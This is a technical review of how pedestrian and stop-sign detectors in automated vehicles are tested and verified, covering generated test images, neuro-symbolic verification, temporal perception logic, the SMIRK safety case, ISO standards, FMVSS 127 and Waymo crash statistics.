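Simulation can produce changes that adjusting a setting cannot. Because the software sets a digital figure's position in the scene, it can label every image automatically. In *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception*, Bhowmick, Özeren and colleagues (2026) gave one digital pedestrian many computer-generated faces. They report that training on a mix of such images and real ones made detection in camera images more robust.

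The label is reliable, but the images vary only in the ways the designers chose. The body and clothes stayed the same. A face is also a small part of what a car's camera records. An adult who appears 34 pixels tall has a head only about 4 pixels high. The faces were also uneven in age, because only 35 of the roughly 24,000 examples used to train the face generator were of people aged 71 to 80.

The face generator does allow gradual changes. It represents each face as a list of 512 numbers, w, and the researchers found a direction d in which faces gain a beard. Adding a multiple of d gives a new face, w + αd. A larger α gives more beard, but too large an α distorts the face. The researchers based the limit on α on picture quality, whereas Hu and colleagues based their thresholds on an experiment on what people recognise.

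Other methods edit or generate whole pictures with diffusion models, which produce an image by removing random noise step by step. *MultiEdit* (2025) includes instructions for changing one person's pose or clothing, and *A Data-Centric Approach to Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* (2025) generates pedestrians in outfits from pastel to dark. *AutoMT* (2025) adds or replaces objects in road images and then turns the result into video. It acknowledges that the scenes may not match reality perfectly but claims they preserve the critical meaning.

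Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DILLEMA*, tested a claim of this kind with human judges. Their software captions a picture and prompts a language model to identify which details could change without affecting the correct answer. The language model then rewrites the caption, for instance changing "cloudy" to "snowy", and a diffusion model generates an image of the new scene that follows the outlines in the original.

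On ImageNet, the error rate of a small classifier, ResNet18, rose from 5% on the original test images to 53% on the generated ones. Human judges found that 299 of 300 randomly chosen generated images still matched their labels. Among generated images that ResNet18 had misclassified, only 82.7% did. These results are hard to reconcile. If about 17% of the misclassified images did not match their labels, and ResNet18 misclassified 53% of all the generated images, then at least 9% of the random sample should not have matched, rather than 0.3%. The researchers used two types of question, which may explain the difference.

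There is much less evidence for pedestrians. Of 100 generated driving scenes, 15 were supposed to contain pedestrians. The judges reached a consensus on 13 of these and found that 11 (84.6%) still showed the pedestrians. On the full set of generated scenes, a network's errors on pedestrians rose by 34 percentage points, but some of these may not have been errors, because the pedestrian may no longer have been there. With only 13 scenes, the true share of lost pedestrians could plausibly be between about 2% and 45%, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from real errors by the network.

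Further training on the generated images raised the network's accuracy on pedestrians from 38% to 62%. But if a generated image no longer shows the pedestrian in its label, training on it teaches the network to detect a pedestrian who isn't there.

### What guarantees that the label is still right

The problem is worse when software searches for failures. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that generates a picture and adjusts it until the system under test gives a wrong answer. A search for pictures in which a detector no longer reports a pedestrian can succeed by confusing the detector or by removing the pedestrian. The method discourages large changes by penalising differences between pixels, but it does not automatically check whether the picture's meaning has changed. The researchers therefore ask people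 whether each picture still belongs to its original class and let them answer "unsure".

*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) measured how often such a search fails with handwritten digits. Two people judged 25 pictures that had changed a classifier's answer and accepted only 11 as valid examples of the original digit. When the researchers kept the generated digits closer to an average digit, the share rose to 80%. The same adjustment could make a test of a pedestrian detector less useful, because the people the detector is most likely to miss may be far from average.

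Automatic checks also have weaknesses. *Evaluating and Enhancing Segmentation Model Robustness with Metamorphic Testing* (2025) limits changes with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when pixels change less. Suppose an edit erases a pedestrian 34 pixels tall and 12 wide from a 1,920-by-1,080-pixel image, changing each of her pixels by 80. The PSNR is about 47 decibels. Brightening every pixel in the image by 20 gives only 22 decibels, so by this measure brightening is the far greater change.

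A second detector can check whether the object is present, but then the test set contains only objects that detector can find. *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (2025) adds objects to photographs and discards an image if the detector YOLOv8x fails to find the new object after three attempts. The researchers rejected another detector because it would have missed more than 60% of the successful additions. Weissl and colleagues check their starting street pictures with the system under test, so an object that the system misses at the outset never enters the test.

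Even when the label is correct, a network may respond to traces of the editing. Kamali, Chatzimparmpas and Nakamura (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, found that generated pictures from 2024 often contained visible flaws. Such flaws could cause a failure that would never occur on a road. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) suggests that they could also hide a real failure, because one detector seemed to find generated objects relatively easily.

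A program that could always tell whether an edited image still shows a pedestrian would already solve the problem the test examines. For now, the guarantee that the pedestrian is still there has to come from a simulator that placed the figure or from people who look at the image. Human checks can be practical if they focus on the apparent failures. If a detector misses pedestrians in 200 of 1,000 edited images, and five people spend five seconds on each of the 200, the checking takes less than an hour and a half of their combined time.

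People also have to decide which changes to test. Marko and colleagues, writing during the COVID-19 pandemic, cited face masks and the clothes people wear to sports and music events as changes in appearance that a system may encounter during its lifetime. They warned that engineers can only guess such changes in advance, so a list of changes that must not matter needs updating as long as the cars are on the road.

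## Using a trained network as a term in a formal specification

An invariance requirement compares a detector's outputs on two versions of an image, but it has no term for what the image shows. A rule such as "stop for a stop sign" needs such a term. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) keeps the logical rule and uses a trained network as the missing predicate.

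They consider a network f that receives pictures from a car's front camera and outputs "left", "right", "accelerate" or "decelerate". It must output "decelerate" as soon as a stop sign appears. Because stop signs, like pedestrians, are so hard to define in pixels, Xie and colleagues propose training a second network, g, only to detect them. The requirement then becomes:

if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate

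They call g a specification network. Developers could train one themselves, take one from a public repository, or get one from a regulator or a testing body such as Germany's TÜV.

*Vehicle* (2024) calls this grounding problem an "embedding gap". It proposes that the engineer write a function connecting a requirement's terms to the numbers a network receives. An engineer can write that function for a quantity such as a car's position but not for a stop sign, so a trained specification network takes the function's place.

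### From two networks to a set of constraints

Xie and colleagues write these requirements in a small formal language, the Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language (NESAL). Each statement contains a condition on the inputs, a list of networks to run and a condition that must hold afterwards. The stop-sign requirement looks like this:

{x₁ = x₂} y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← g(x₂) {y₂ = yes → y₁ = decelerate}

In words, if both networks receive the same image and g outputs "yes", f must output "decelerate".

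To check this for every possible image, a program translates both networks into arithmetic constraints, with a variable for each neuron. A common type of neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The program includes these constraints for every neuron, then adds the condition that the rule is violated, meaning that g outputs "yes" and f outputs something other than "decelerate".

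A constraint solver then searches for numbers that satisfy all the conditions. Any solution describes an image that violates the requirement, so if the solver proves that there is none, the requirement holds for every image. In the paper's Theorem 1, "satisfiable" is a misprint for "unsatisfiable", since the requirement holds when the negated formula has no solution.

As a toy example, suppose an image consists of a single number x, which measures how red a sign looks on a scale from 0 to 1. The network g outputs "yes" when x is above 0.6, and f decelerates when x is above 0.7. The solver searches for an x above 0.6 but not above 0.7 and finds 0.65, perhaps a sign with some snow on it. Now replace g with a less sensitive network that outputs "yes" only when x is above 0.8. No number is both above 0.8 and at most 0.7, so the solver proves the requirement, even though f has not changed and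 still does not decelerate for the sign at 0.65.

### Experiments on digits and traffic signs

Xie and colleagues built their verifier on Marabou, an existing solver for neural networks. They tested it on handwritten digits and on German traffic signs shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels, using three properties:

- **Agreement:** if g, which detects a single class, outputs "yes", then f chooses that class.
- **Confidence:** if an image resembles the training data and f assigns it to a class, f's confidence is above a set level.
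- **Equivalence:** f and g, two networks for the same task, never differ by more than a set amount.

With ten classes, a range of limits and five repetitions, they had 2,200 tasks, of which 2,000 concerned confidence.

| Property | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Counterexamples, with one timeout | Proved for all networks |
| Confidence | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |
| Equivalence | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |

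The proofs account for 50 of the 2,200 tasks. Xie and colleagues attribute the many counterexamples to the fact that they had not trained the networks to satisfy any of the properties. They wanted to show that the method works with an existing solver, and did not aim to verify large networks. In the agreement test on traffic signs, f had three hidden layers of 12 neurons and g had three of 5, with about 5,200 weights in total. Each of the 51 neurons can be on or off, which gives up to 2⁵¹ combinations, or about two quadrillion. A solver can rule out most of them without checking each one, but the number of combinations doubles with every extra neuron.

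The proofs for traffic signs are surprising, because agreement had to hold for every possible image, including random noise. Xie and colleagues believe that the low resolution explains them. Another possibility is that some of the specification networks never output "yes", which would make the property true whatever f does. This could happen with a very small network trained to pick out one class. The paper gives no accuracy figures for the specification networks, so both explanations remain possible. Using the solver to search for an image that makes g output "yes" would settle the question.

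The specification network for the confidence property was an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error suggests that the image is unlike the training data, so the check excludes it. This filter made the counterexamples for digits more meaningful, which helps engineers find faults. Without it, they were often random noise, and none looked close to a real digit. But the filter also narrows the guarantee. An autoencoder trained on ordinary street scenes might poorly reconstruct an image of a person lying in the road, and the check would then exclude that image.

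### When the specification network misses the sign

Suppose the car approaches a stop sign covered in snow. The table shows how the requirement treats each combination of outputs.

| | f outputs "decelerate" | f outputs another command |
|---|---|---|
| **g outputs "yes"** | Requirement met; the car slows down | Requirement violated; the solver can find the image |
| **g outputs "no"** | Requirement met; the car slows down | Requirement met, although the car ignores the sign |

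In the last case, the verifier certifies a failure as compliance because the requirement's premise is false, which makes the requirement vacuously true. Networks trained to satisfy a rule can also do so by making its premise false.

If g wrongly outputs "yes" for a red advertisement, the solver reports f's correct decision to drive on as a violation. An engineer who then retrains f on that image teaches the car to brake for advertisements. The requirement doesn't limit needless braking, since a network that always outputs "decelerate" satisfies it.

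A successful proof is still useful because it means that g also misses every stop sign that f ignores, so f's miss rate cannot be higher than g's on the same signs. Suppose a testing body finds that its reference network misses 2% of stop signs in a large, varied test. Any driving network that passes verification against it would ignore at most 2% of those signs. The testing body could therefore measure one network thoroughly and use it to check many others. But the 2% would come from a test on examples, so it might not apply in conditions that the test left out.

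### Whether different training prevents shared mistakes

Xie and colleagues consider it crucial to train g on a different dataset from f, preferably with a different architecture and training settings, to avoid systematic errors. This helps if a mistake comes from something specific to one network's training, such as a batch of wrong labels, but it helps less if some images are difficult for every network.

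Suppose that snow covers 5% of stop signs. Two separately trained networks, f and g, each miss 90% of the snowy signs and 1% of the others, and their errors are independent within each group. Each network then misses about 5.5% of all signs. If their errors were independent overall, both would miss the same sign about 0.3% of the time. Because snow affects both networks, they both miss the same sign about 4.1% of the time. So g also misses about three-quarters of the signs that f misses, and the verifier accepts f's errors on those signs.

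Real detectors share difficulties of this kind, such as pedestrians whose legs are hidden. Two datasets can also have the same gap, for instance if neither includes wheelchair users among its pedestrians. Xie and colleagues did not measure how often their pairs of networks made the same mistakes.

Developers could collect images of snowy signs specifically for g. They would then have to choose between using those images only for g, which makes the check more independent, and also training f on them, which probably makes the car safer.

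NESAL also allows the two networks to receive different images. For a close-up of a sign, the condition on the inputs could require the images to match except in a small rectangle, where f's image may contain anything. The solver would then check whether f still responds to a partly covered sign when g recognises the same sign uncovered. Xie and colleagues did not test this, and it would work only for obstructions that an engineer can describe.

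A specification can also use a network that generates the object instead of one that recognises it. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report on an annual contest for verification tools. A generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks that the estimate is close to the distance the generator received. This avoids vacuous truth if the generator works, because every image then contains a vehicle. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce from those five numbers.

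### Searching for images that break a rule

Developers can also look for the missing predicates inside the network they are testing. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, do this to extend adversarial attacks. An ordinary attack searches for the smallest change to an image that changes the network's answer. Their concept-based property attack searches for the smallest change that breaks a rule, such as:

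red(x) ∧ octagonal(x) → stop_sign(x)

A sign classifier usually has no output for "red" or "octagonal". Dankworth and Schwalbe propose attaching a small linear classifier for each concept to one of the network's hidden layers. They would train each of these classifiers on a few labelled images and leave the original network unchanged.

In *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, Schwalbe (2022) had already used this technique to monitor object detectors with rules such as "eyes usually belong to an obstacle". If a concept classifier finds eyes where the detector reports no object, the detector may have missed a pedestrian. Schwalbe reports that the method could uncover a substantial number of detector errors at runtime.

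The attack needs a degree of truth for the whole rule. One way to calculate it is to multiply the values joined by "and", and to treat "if A then B" as "not both A and not-B". If "red" is 0.9, "octagonal" is 0.8 and "stop sign" is 0.3, the rule's truth is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. Existing attack methods can then adjust the pixels to push this value towards 0, because they can calculate how each pixel affects it.

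The attack might make the network reject a sign that is still red and octagonal, or turn the sign grey while the concept classifier still outputs "red". The rule that anything not octagonal is not a stop sign can reveal another kind of error, in which the network may still confidently label an image "stop sign" when the "octagonal" classifier no longer detects an octagon. An ordinary attack would not count this as a success because the final label is unchanged.

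Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that their attack has no more successful outputs than an ordinary attack on the same class, because success requires the concepts to be present as well as a wrong label. They expect this restriction to make the search more efficient and the resulting images more useful for retraining. But having fewer successful outputs may also make them harder to find, and in their position paper they only plan the experiments that would test these claims.

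Attaching concept classifiers takes less work than training separate networks, but the check is less independent. If snow stops the early layers from responding to red or to an octagon, the rule's premise is false and the rule holds vacuously. The method is better suited to catching errors in later layers, where the network has detected the parts of an object but still assigns the wrong class.

### Checking a detector's outputs over time

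A rule can also compare a detector's current output with its earlier outputs. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) presents spatio-temporal perception logic for this purpose. Rules in this logic can refer to an object's class, confidence score, position and area at different times. A program checks recordings against these rules, in some cases without ground truth (a record of what was really there).

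One of their requirements addresses a problem in the Tempe crash. The system must give every new object a class within one second, and must not change that class until the object disappears. For an object that already has a class, the logic expresses this as follows:

always, for every object a and every later object b: if b is the same object as a, then class(b) = class(a)

Hekmatnejad and colleagues tested this on six KITTI images covering a fifth of a second. A detector labelled a cyclist "cyclist" in the first two images, "pedestrian" in the third and "cyclist" again in the fourth, which violated the requirement. In Tempe, the label first changed 5.2 seconds before impact, so a program that checked the requirement live could have warned of a problem four seconds before the system detected the emergency. But if labels change this easily in ordinary traffic, such a program would also give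 many needless warnings. The researchers suggest engineers could relax the requirement, for example to a correct class in four images out of five.

A consistent label can still be wrong. Uber's software would have satisfied the requirement if it had labelled the woman "other" throughout.

Vacuous truth is a problem here too. Another requirement is that when a pedestrian scores above 0.8, the score must stay above 0.7 for one second and the pedestrian's box must not overlap another. The six images satisfied this requirement only because no pedestrian scored above 0.8. Most of the example rules also assume that the detector always detects objects, so a pedestrian it never reports cannot cause a violation.

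These rules are more useful when a detector finds someone and then loses them. Under one rule, if an object with a high score disappears anywhere but the edge of the image, another object must be hiding it. Hekmatnejad and colleagues used this rule to check the labels supplied with 21 KITTI recordings and found inconsistent "largely occluded" labels in 17 of them. In a recording of 390 images, the program found three such labels in less than two seconds. Another of their examples uses lidar data to look for objects the perception system has missed, so it can reveal some failures that checking the detector's output alone cannot.

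### How large a network current tools can handle

Checking a recording requires only the detector's outputs, but proving a property for every image requires a solver to analyse the whole network. The annual verification competition gives some idea of the network sizes researchers now attempt. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. The table describes three of its image tasks, which all require a network's answer to stay the same after small numerical changes to an image.

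| Networks | Parameters | Changes to the image |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers for small photographs | 68,000 to 76,000 | Up to 1/255 of the brightness range |
| German traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Five limits, from 1 to 15 units per pixel |
| VGGNet16, for everyday photographs | 138 million | From a single pixel to the whole image |

The organisers set problems of these sizes, but a tool may fail to solve a problem within the time limit. The designers of the transformers made them shallow and narrow because this type of network is hard to verify. As a result, the transformers classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. The competition also includes a simplified version of the object detector YOLO.

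The traffic-sign networks have several hundred times as many parameters as the one in Xie and colleagues' agreement test. But each competition task covers only small changes to one image, while the agreement property covers every possible image. The competition results are therefore not evidence that a solver could prove the stop-sign requirement for a network that large.

Such requirements have become easier to write, however. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that the competition's standard format could describe only one network at a time, which ruled out properties that relate f to g. Xie and colleagues had to extend Marabou's input language. According to Ladner and colleagues, the version of the standard format released in 2026 allows several networks in one property, and most tools could already handle most of the benchmarks written in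 it.

Proofs about small changes also don't cover signs from another country. The largest traffic-sign network classified 96% of German test signs correctly, but only 88% of Belgian signs and 82% of Chinese signs, even though every class tested also exists in the German dataset.

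## Safety requirements that allow for recognition errors

No solver can yet prove that a network recognises every pedestrian, so a realistic safety requirement limits how often recognition may fail and specifies what the rest of the car must do when it fails. Engineers already treat brakes and sensors this way, which also fail at some rate. Recognition errors are harder to manage because the same coat or posture can cause them repeatedly.

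### Limits on perceptual uncertainty

Czarnecki and Salay propose applying a method from the science of measurement to perception. An international guide to measurement treats accuracy, the closeness of a result to the true value, as only a qualitative idea, because nobody knows the true value. Engineers who follow the guide identify and assess every source of uncertainty. For perception, they would treat a detector's score on a test set as one piece of evidence about its performance on the road, and would also have to consider how well the test set represents the road.

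The concept specification covers facts about pedestrians, such as pose, and variations, such as clothing. The performance specification limits how much uncertainty is allowed in each driving situation, according to the risk that a wrong decision will cause a crash.

Czarnecki and Salay give no numerical limits, but an invented example shows how engineers might derive them. Suppose developers tolerate one crash caused by a missed pedestrian per 100 million kilometres, and every miss causes a crash. A car that has to brake for a pedestrian once every 1,000 kilometres on city streets could miss at most one pedestrian in 100,000 and stay within that limit, while a car that has to do so once every million kilometres on a motorway could miss one in 100.

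A detector can meet a limit on its average miss rate while missing every member of one group. If wheelchair users make up 1% of the pedestrians on a road, a detector that misses all of them but detects everyone else has a miss rate of 1%, which would satisfy the motorway limit. Engineers can prevent this by setting a separate limit for each variation in the concept specification, but this doesn't cover variations they didn't think to list.

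Czarnecki and Salay identify seven sources of uncertainty:

- an unclear definition of the concept
- situations missing from the training and test data
- scenes that hide information, for example through distance or occlusion
- the limits of the sensors
- disagreements and mistakes among the people who label images
- doubt about what the network has learned
- differences between the training conditions and the road

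Engineers can measure some of these directly. For instance, disagreement between labellers indicates how unclear the concept is. But the proposal is a position paper and leaves the systematic measurement and control of all seven to later work.

Perception engineers often distinguish between uncertainty about an object's existence, its class and its state, which includes position, speed and posture.

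| Uncertainty about | Example | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A weak lidar signal may come from a person or from spray | Slow down while the sensors collect more data |
| Class | An object at the kerb may be a child or a litter bin | Leave as much room as a child would need |
| State | A child at the kerb may be standing still or starting to run | Plan for every position she could soon reach |

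Separate limits are useful because a system can meet one and fail another. In Tempe, Uber's software detected an object more than five seconds before impact, but it discarded the object's motion history when it changed the object's classification.

### SMIRK as a worked example

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* gives an example of such requirements in a complete safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. SMIRK runs only in a simulator. Its operational design domain is a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h.

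SMIRK has four robustness requirements for pedestrians within 50 metres and in the camera's view. It must identify them whatever their size, appearance or upright pose, and it must perform as required in every situation within its domain. The appearance requirement covers an unlimited number of people, but the simulator offered only eight human figures. The developers used three for training, two for internal tests and three for final verification. The last three were a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker.

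The table compares three numerical requirements with the verification results. The anomaly detector is a second network that rejects images unlike the training data.

| Requirement | Limit | Pedestrian detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

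The detector alone produced too many false alarms. Adding the anomaly detector solved that problem but made misses about 18 times as common. SMIRK still met the limit on misses. For five-image sequences, the written requirement allows two or more misses in up to 1% of sequences, but the developers tested against a limit of 3%. With the anomaly detector, SMIRK passed that test but did not meet the written requirement.

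The averages also combine results that differed widely between the three figures. The anomaly detector caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres. Of these, 2,546 were images of the construction worker and only 13 were of the woman. All three figures appeared in the same scenarios, so each should account for about a third of the close images. On that basis, SMIRK missed about 9% of the construction worker's images within 50 metres, above the 7% limit. The safety case concludes that SMIRK met all its requirements because it applied this limit only to the three figures together and to the child separately.

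A component meant to keep the car from braking for cones and boxes mostly rejected a construction worker instead. No construction worker appeared in the training data, so his unfamiliar clothes are a likely cause, although the figures also differed in other ways.

The developers then tested the whole braking system. Six factors, including the pedestrian's appearance and crossing angle and the car's speed, gave 2,430 combinations. They chose 25 scenarios that covered every pair of factor values, though not every combination of three. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, so SMIRK had almost no time to slow down. In another 13 scenarios, designed to provoke needless braking, SMIRK never braked for a simple shape.

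SMIRK's developers judged that needless braking is harder for a driver to control than a failure to detect a pedestrian, because the driver can still brake for someone the system misses. This reasoning supports having a driver-assistance system reject doubtful detections, but it doesn't apply to a car without a driver.

### A person lying in the road

SMIRK's main safety requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. This includes a pedestrian who has collapsed in the road. But the more detailed pose requirement covers only upright people, and the safety case states that SMIRK is not designed for people sitting or lying on the road.

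Suppose SMIRK's radar detects someone lying down 40 metres ahead. The pedestrian detector learned only from upright figures, so it may not recognise the person. If it does recognise them, the anomaly detector may reject the image as unfamiliar. SMIRK would not brake in either case, but it would still satisfy its pose requirement.

The restriction is useful if it leads the car's designers to make another component responsible for people lying down. SMIRK's developers assume that the car will have other safety systems, including collision avoidance. An obstacle detector that brakes for anything solid in the lane could protect a person lying there without classifying them. But if every component's safety case excludes people lying down, the car can run someone over even though every component meets its requirements.

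### Why repeated looks help less than expected

A car usually has more than one chance to detect a pedestrian. At ten images a second, it has ten chances in one second. If a detector misses 5% of pedestrians in each image and the errors are independent, the probability of missing someone in all ten is:

0.05¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000000000001, or about one in ten trillion

Now suppose the detector never recognises the 5% of pedestrians who wear certain clothing, but always recognises everyone else. Its miss rate is still 5% for a single image, but it is also 5% over ten images. A test that counts images separately can't distinguish this detector from the first one.

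Real detectors fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose 5% of pedestrians are hard to recognise, and the detector misses each of them in 80% of images and each of the others in about 1%. The average miss rate is again 5%. The probability of missing someone ten times in a row is now about 0.05 × 0.8¹⁰, or one in 190. That is much lower than 5%, but about 55 billion times as high as it would be if the misses were independent.

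SMIRK's results show the same effect. Working alone, its pedestrian detector missed 0.14% of pedestrians within 80 metres. Two or more misses occurred in 0.13% of five-image sequences, about 70 times as often as the roughly 0.002% expected if misses were independent. This may be partly because people entering or leaving the picture remain cut off by its edge for several images. The detector missed 16% of people in that position.

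The anomaly detector makes errors even more persistent. Once it rejects an object, SMIRK keeps treating that object as an anomaly, whatever later images show. This rule prevents a cone from triggering the brakes after one false match, but it also prevents SMIRK from correcting the error when it has wrongly rejected a person.

Checking several images helps when the cause of the error changes between them. A distant pedestrian covers more pixels as the car approaches, and random camera noise differs from image to image. But the pedestrian's clothing and posture may stay the same until the collision, so they could cause the same error in every image. Engineers should therefore report how many people the detector missed throughout an encounter, as well as how many images it got wrong.

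### When several sensors fail together

Adding sensors can help where adding images does not, because lidar and radar respond to different properties of a person. Suppose a car has a camera, a lidar and a radar, each of which misses 5% of pedestrians and reports a pedestrian in 1% of scenes that have none. The table shows the combined error rates if their errors are independent.

| The car brakes when | Pedestrians missed | Empty scenes that cause braking |
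|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor reports a pedestrian | 0.0125% | 2.97% |
| At least two sensors do | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| All three do | 14.3% | 0.0001% |

Extra sensors reduce misses only if the car can brake without all of them agreeing. SMIRK brakes only after the radar has found an object, the camera network has labelled it a pedestrian and further checks have accepted the result. Each step removes false alarms but can also miss a real pedestrian.

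Engineers also need to test the assumption that sensors fail independently. Black fabric can make both a camera and a lidar miss a pedestrian, and a parked van may hide a child from all three sensors. Suppose one-tenth of each sensor's misses have causes that affect every sensor. These shared causes alone would make all three miss 0.5% of pedestrians, 40 times the figure in the first row of the table. Reducing the misses that are specific to each sensor would barely change this result.

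Software can also undo the benefit of using different sensors. If a single network combines their signals and was never trained on images of people lying down, it may discard a clear lidar outline of someone in that position. A separate rule to brake for any occupied space would avoid this.

### What the ISO standards ask for

ISO 26262 assumes that rigorous enough development will reduce the risk from software faults to an acceptable level. It sorts risks into four levels, A to D, and recommends design, verification and testing methods for each. Like other traditional automotive safety standards, it does not start from a permitted miss rate.

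Salay and Czarnecki estimated that about half of the verification and testing methods remain usable without a specification. They counted each method recommended in the standard once and each highly recommended method twice. For each of the four risk levels, they divided the total for the usable methods by the total for all methods, then averaged the results.

| Condition | Usable verification methods | Usable testing methods |
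|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the software | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the software | 26% | 97% |

A neural network that detects pedestrians usually has neither a complete specification nor an inner structure that people can interpret. At most 26% of verification methods and 52% of testing methods can then be used. These figures do not measure how many faults each method would find, but they suggest that writing even a partial specification would be especially valuable for testing.

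ISO 26262 also covers only hazards caused by malfunctions. A detector can miss a pedestrian in a reflective jacket even when its software runs as built and its hardware works properly. ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses such hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It also covers foreseeable misuse, but not deliberate attacks.

Under ISO 21448, developers identify the conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour and assess the risk. If the risk is unreasonable, they change the system or restrict its use. They then test known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. When they discover a new scenario, such as a person in an unusual costume, they add it to the known ones and repeat the process. Developers may release the system when they can argue that the remaining risk is small enough. The difficulty is estimating how many dangerous scenarios the search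 has missed.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is specific to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Developers who follow it must derive safety requirements for the AI component from those for the vehicle, and manage training and test data as carefully as other safety-related parts of the design. They must also support their safety argument with evidence and monitor the system after release. Neither this standard nor ISO 21448 prescribes a maximum miss rate for pedestrians, so developers have to choose and justify one themselves.

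SMIRK's safety case follows a similar process, AMLAS, from the University of York, which requires 34 pieces of documentation. These did not prevent the gap between the written and tested limits on repeated misses, so someone still has to check the reasoning that a standard requires developers to record.

### The American pedestrian braking rule

American regulators regulate more directly, by specifying track tests that new cars must pass. NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) in May 2024. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, cars and light trucks must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake automatically for them at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). NHTSA estimated that the whole standard, which also covers collisions with other vehicles, would save at least 360 lives a year.

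The pedestrian tests require a car to avoid a mannequin at increasing speeds. The scenarios include pedestrians crossing the road and pedestrians standing or walking in the car's lane. In one test, the mannequin comes out from behind an obstruction. NHTSA corrected an error in that scenario in November 2024.

Carmakers do not have to comply with the NHTSA rule yet. It set a deadline of 1 September 2029 for most manufacturers and gave small ones another year. On 24 November 2026, the agency proposed delaying both deadlines by two years, to 2031 and 2032. The delay is still a proposal, open to public comment for 60 days, although NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* presents it as an extension. The original deadlines remain in force unless the agency adopts a final rule. A legal challenge that carmakers brought in January 2025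 was on hold when National Law Review described it in 2026.

The agency's administrator said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, the systems in 2025 models did not consistently avoid collisions at high speed and in low light. Safety advocates called the delay unnecessary, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026).

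About a week after the proposal, IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reported that 20 manufacturers had fitted automatic braking to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States. The announcements are compatible because the voluntary commitment was to fit the technology, while FMVSS 127 sets a much harder performance test.

NHTSA has also asked for evidence about needless braking. *NHTSA*, an article in the trucking publication Land Line, reports drivers' complaints that overpass shadows had triggered the brakes on heavy trucks. FMVSS 127 does not apply to those trucks, but carmakers that lower a detection threshold to pass its night tests also risk more needless braking.

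A pass would be good evidence about the test scenario but weaker evidence about other people. If a car avoids the same mannequin in ten independent runs, its true failure rate in that scenario could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Those runs also give no direct evidence about a different outfit or posture, as the tests with reflective strips showed.

### Crash records of driverless cars

The best evidence that a car can be safe despite recognition errors comes from driverless taxis. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars up to January 2025 with estimates for human drivers in the same cities (Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin). Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists.

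Waymo later published figures for 127 million miles, up to September 2025, showing 91% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than estimated for human drivers. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that learned perception is too unreliable for any safe car. Several kinds of sensor, cautious planning and a restricted operating area may compensate for many recognition errors.

Waymo compiled both sets of figures, and the 2025 study's researchers worked for the company, although a scientific journal reviewed and published the study. Human crash rates are also uncertain because drivers do not report every collision to the police. Modest errors in the estimate could not explain a gap of 92%, but the figures apply only to Waymo's cars in the places where it operates, not to another company's system or to the emergency braking in an ordinary car.

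Pedestrian deaths are too rare for a firm comparison between driverless fleets and human drivers. American drivers kill roughly one pedestrian per 450 million miles, or about 0.3 per 127 million miles. A driverless fleet with no pedestrian deaths over 127 million miles might therefore be much safer than human drivers or no safer.

The totals are even less informative about people whose appearance is unusual. Suppose, in an invented example, that human drivers would injure 40 pedestrians over some distance, that driverless cars injure three, and that people in reflective clothing make up 1% of those whom human drivers would injure, or 0.4 people. If driverless cars were five times as dangerous to this group as human drivers, they would injure two of them. Even if those two were added to the original three, the total would be five, still 88% below the human figure.

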